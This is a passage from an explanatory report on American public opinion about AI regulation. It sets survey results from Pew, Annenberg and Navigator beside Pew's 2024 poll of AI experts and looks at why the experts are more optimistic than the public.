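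Pew's main questions also don't mention any drawbacks of regulation, such as higher prices or slower medical research. People often approve of every goal when they don't have to choose among them. In the AP-NORC survey, most adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, limit environmental harm, grow the economy and keep AI under control, but a bill might force a choice among these goals.

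Like its concern-excitement question, Pew's regulation questions don't measure how AI ranks against other issues. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. A voter who wants more regulation but chooses a candidate because of food prices gives politicians little reason to act on AI. Navigator also found that people most trusted independent experts, outside government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. Some people who want more regulation might therefore oppose a bill that gave the job to a federal agency.

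The political scientist Philip Converse made a more general criticism of opinion polls in 1964. He found that many Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years switched sides as if at random, and concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered only because an interviewer asked. The evidence on AI is more reassuring. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys taken about four months apart, and 1,241 people answered both. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The report gives no such figure for its question on regulation.

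The best reply to these doubts is that pollsters keep finding a majority for more regulation however they word the question. Pew asked what people feared the government would do, Annenberg asked whether the government had already done too little, too much or about the right amount, and Navigator asked whether people wanted more or less regulation. The table also gives the share of each party on the "too little" side.

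| Survey | Too little, or want more | Too much, or want less | Democrats (too little) | Republicans (too little) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2023 (chatbots; only people who had heard of ChatGPT) | 67% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Pew, August 2024 | 58% | 21% | 64% | 55% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 65% | 8% | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 68% | 8% | 80% | 58% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | 66% | 12% | 74% | 61% |

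Annenberg's result is the most useful check on Pew's. Its surveys were smaller, with 1,330 and 1,320 adults, but they made it easy for people to say they were satisfied with things as they were. Only 26% did so in the first survey and 22% in the second. The question was about what the government had done so far, so the answers also depended less on guesses about the future. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a majority for more regulation in a separate University of Southern California survey.

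Patterson's claim that the demand isn't partisan needs some qualification. In Annenberg's first survey, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". Among Republicans, 53% said so, but that figure is based on only 510 respondents and has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so that survey alone can't establish that most Republicans agreed. But more than half of Republicans gave that answer in all five surveys, which would be unlikely if the true figure were below half.

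The other questions in the table produced similar results, so Pew's wording probably doesn't explain the majority. But like Pew's, those questions don't include specific laws or their costs. A politician who proposes some regulation of AI can expect a sympathetic public at first, but support for a particular bill could fall once opponents describe its costs.

Opinion on a concrete proposal can also shift while opinion on the general question barely changes. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share saying that the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points, which may be due to chance, while opposition to building new data centers nearby rose by 12 points, from 49% to 61%.

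## How the public compares with AI experts

In 2024, AI experts were about three times as likely as the American public to expect AI to be good for the country, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers about regulating it. Both findings come from Pew Research Center's April 2025 report, which combines the August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, an online survey of 1,013 AI experts, and 30 interviews with experts who had taken that survey.

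### Who the experts are

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew made one from the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included large research conferences such as NeurIPS, smaller ones on ethics and fairness, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited all of those people to take the survey.

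Of those 7,933 people, 6,850 never opened the survey, 41 refused or gave up partway, and 29 failed the opening questions, which checked that they worked on AI and lived in the US. The remaining 1,013, about 13% of those invited, completed it. Pew gives the response rate as 12% because it also counts the 444 people it had no way to contact.

The expert survey opened on 14 August 2024, but the first 600 invitations brought so few replies that Pew waited for the academic year to begin. It then tested a $25 gift card on 400 people, found that it helped, and launched the full survey on 3 October. Most of the experts therefore probably answered in October, about two months after the public and shortly before the presidential election.

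The expert survey had a 13% response rate, higher than the public panel's 3%, but Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers as it does the public's because it lacked reliable figures on the profession. Each expert counts equally, and Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who replied.

Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the expert survey, treating it as a simple random sample. But Pew invited every expert it could reach, so the sample depended on who chose to reply. The margin is a rough guide to how much the figures might vary, and it doesn't measure any difference in views between the 13% who replied and the rest.

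Of the experts who replied, 74% were men and 40% were under 30. Two-thirds worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, while 40% were students. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the sample skews young because many graduate students write and present papers at these conferences. The typical "AI expert" in Pew's figures is an academic researcher, often a junior one.

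Half of the experts were Asian, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black, so Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to report their answers separately. It partly made up for this in the interviews by choosing roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, and of men and women. The interviews illustrate what some experts think, but 30 people chosen this way can't show how common any opinion is.

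### Where experts and the public disagree

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
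| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

Many of the Americans who weren't optimistic about AI's impact on the country weren't pessimistic either. Among the public, 35% expected harm, 33% expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 16% weren't sure. The corresponding figures for experts were 15%, 23% and 6%. Public uncertainty doesn't account for the gap in optimism, which is even wider than in the table when only those who took a side are counted. Of those, 79% of experts (56% out of 71%) and 33% of the public (17% out of 52%) expected a positive impact.

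Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, but the two groups often agreed about particular occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, about 60% expected fewer for journalists, and about half expected fewer for software engineers. Experts may have been more likely to think that new jobs would replace lost ones, since 19% of them expected AI to create more jobs overall, compared with 5% of the public. Another 33% of experts expected little difference.

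Truck driving is the main exception to the experts' optimism about jobs. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of trucking jobs was 29 percentage points higher among experts than among the public. Pew asked only half of each sample this question, but the gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 5 points. The public may expect fewer losses because more of them doubt that AI can drive well. Only 19% said today's AI would drive someone from one place to another better than a human driver, compared with 51% of experts. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% to 23%), while the public was more worried about teachers and doctors.

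Although the experts were generally more optimistic than the public, more of them predicted job losses in trucking and law because they expected AI to be more capable.

### Where they agree

When asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts said not far enough, close to the public's 58%. Experts were somewhat more likely than the public to say too far, by 28% to 21%, and fewer of them were unsure (16%).

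The experts' answers are good evidence that wanting regulation doesn't depend on being uneasy about AI. Only 15% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, but 56% worried about lax regulation, so at least 41% worried about lax regulation without being more concerned than excited. The equivalent minimum for the public is 7%.

Among experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among the public, the figures were 62% and 59%. Only 9% of experts had no confidence at all in the government, compared with 21% of the public. One university researcher told Pew that members of Congress at hearings on AI "don't understand it at all", but still thought regulation very important.

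AI experts and the public shared several worries. In both groups, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions, and 70% of experts and 66% of the public were as concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected AI to be good for elections. The groups differed far more on job losses, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts extremely or very concerned.

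Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% to 19%), and a quarter of the public weren't sure.

### How the experts differ from one another

Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts. 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive impact on the US, compared with 36% of the women. The men were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% to 30%) and to expect to benefit personally (81% to 64%). Men were also more optimistic among the public, but the gap was smaller, with 22% of men and 12% of women expecting a positive impact on the country.

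Pew's data don't show why the gender gap is wider among experts. One possibility is that women in the field think AI serves them less well. 27% of female experts thought the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts.

Because men and women differed so much, the headline figure of 56% depends on how many of each replied. If *m* is the share of men, and everyone is either a man or a woman, then

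63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56

which gives *m* = 20/27, or about 0.74. Pew's appendix on the experts' backgrounds also gives 74% men. The match is slightly lucky, because only 21% were women and the other 5% gave a different answer or none. Leaving those people out, men made up 78% of the rest, and the formula would give 57%. Rounding and the missing 5% can account for the difference.

With equal numbers of men and women, the result would have been

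0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5

or about 50%. This isn't a better estimate of what AI experts think, since the profession itself is probably mostly male. But it shows that "most experts expect AI to be good for the country" could become "half of them do" without anyone changing their mind. The gap with the public would shrink from 39 points to about 33. Even a sample made up entirely of female experts, at 36%, would be more than twice as optimistic as the public.

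Experts' opinions of companies vary more by workplace than their other views do. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The sample included three times as many university staff as company staff. With equal numbers, just under 50% would have lacked confidence, so the finding that most experts distrust companies is less secure than the finding that experts are more optimistic than the public.

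Experts who are enthusiastic about AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. The share of all invited experts who expect a positive impact would be as low as the public's 17% only if about 11% of those who didn't reply expected one, compared with 56% of those who did.

### Why the experts are more optimistic

The experts' demographics can explain only a little of the gap. In Pew's 2024 survey of the public, Asian adults were the most optimistic racial group, with 31% expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country (Pew's figures for them cover only English speakers). If the public had the same racial mix as the experts, its figure would rise from 17% to about 24%. Matching the experts' age and sex as well would probably raise it further. Still, none of the age, sex or racial groups that Pew reported was close to the experts'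 56%.

Experts may be more optimistic because they know more about AI. Nearly all of them (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts had found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. In 2023, members of the public who had heard a lot about AI were less worried than the rest, but their level of concern was still about three times that of experts in 2024. Knowledge also doesn't easily explain why male and female experts disagree so much.

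Knowing how to build AI doesn't mean knowing how it will affect a country. Predicting its effect on jobs requires some knowledge of economics, and predicting whether it will cause major harm requires some familiarity with research on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey about the risk of human extinction from AI, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The experts' greater knowledge is a good reason to listen to them about what AI can do, but a weaker reason to accept their predictions about society.

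Another explanation is that experts stand to gain from AI. They work in a growing field, and three-quarters of them expected to benefit personally. Working on AI might make people optimistic, but people who are already optimistic might also be more likely to choose the work. When the podcast's host suggested to Yam that people who thought AI harmful might not enter the field, she agreed and added, "Maybe they wouldn't still be there."

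Company employees were only somewhat more optimistic than academics, with 63% of them expecting a positive impact on the US, compared with 55% of university experts. If self-interest were the main cause of experts' optimism, one would expect a much larger gap. Academics are an imperfect comparison group, however, because they may depend on AI for grants and many of the students among them will look for jobs at AI companies. Self-interest better explains the 21-point difference over whether companies can be trusted, although employees may also know things about their employers that academics don't.

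Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar pattern when they asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on publicly available data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among people who research or develop AI, 31% were in favor, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help their careers. Their survey is much weaker evidence than Pew's, because it covered only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, whom they recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

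The two groups may also have understood the questions differently. Pew gave the public a one-sentence definition of AI before its questions, but the published questions for experts include none. Experts also seem to count more things as AI: 79% said people in the US interact with it at least several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did so themselves. An expert may be thinking of spam filters and maps, and someone else only of chatbots. Yam accepted that "major harm" could be ambiguous too, since experts might picture a catastrophe and the public might picture lost jobs or weaker relationships.

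The gap also appears when the questions are more precise, so different meanings can't easily explain all of it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030. The median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. (The report's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which appears to be a mistake.) Experts also predicted faster progress on most of the institute's other questions. They do seem to expect more from the technology, though these forecasts don't show whether they expect it to turn out well.

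Pew's surveys show that the gap doesn't come only from public uncertainty or from the number of men in the expert sample. They can't separate the effects of knowledge, self-interest and choice of career, because experts differ from the public in all of these ways at once. Researchers could test this better by following students from before they enter the field, or by asking both groups factual questions about AI and comparing people with similar scores. The surveys also can't show which group is right, because most of the predictions cover the period to about 2044.

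### Evidence since 2024

Pew doesn't appear to have surveyed experts again. Its 2026 reports, including those by McClain and Park and by Yam and colleagues, cover only the public, and Stanford HAI was still using the 2024 expert figures in 2026. Other comparisons have also found the public more pessimistic than experts. In 2025 research by Elon University, reported by Stanford HAI, 48% of US adults and 30% of experts expected AI to do more harm than good to people's ability to make decisions and solve problems by 2035. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarizes an earlier study in which US voters and AI experts both favored regulation, but the public thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and would be more serious.

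None of these studies repeats Pew's questions, so nobody knows whether the gap has grown or shrunk. Comparing the public's 2026 answers on jobs with the experts' 39% from 2024 would mix the difference between the groups with two years of change. Experts may have become more worried about jobs too, as AI improved. Their 53% on confidence in the government is probably the most out of date, because they answered under President Biden, and the public's answers to the same question shifted sharply along party lines after he left office.
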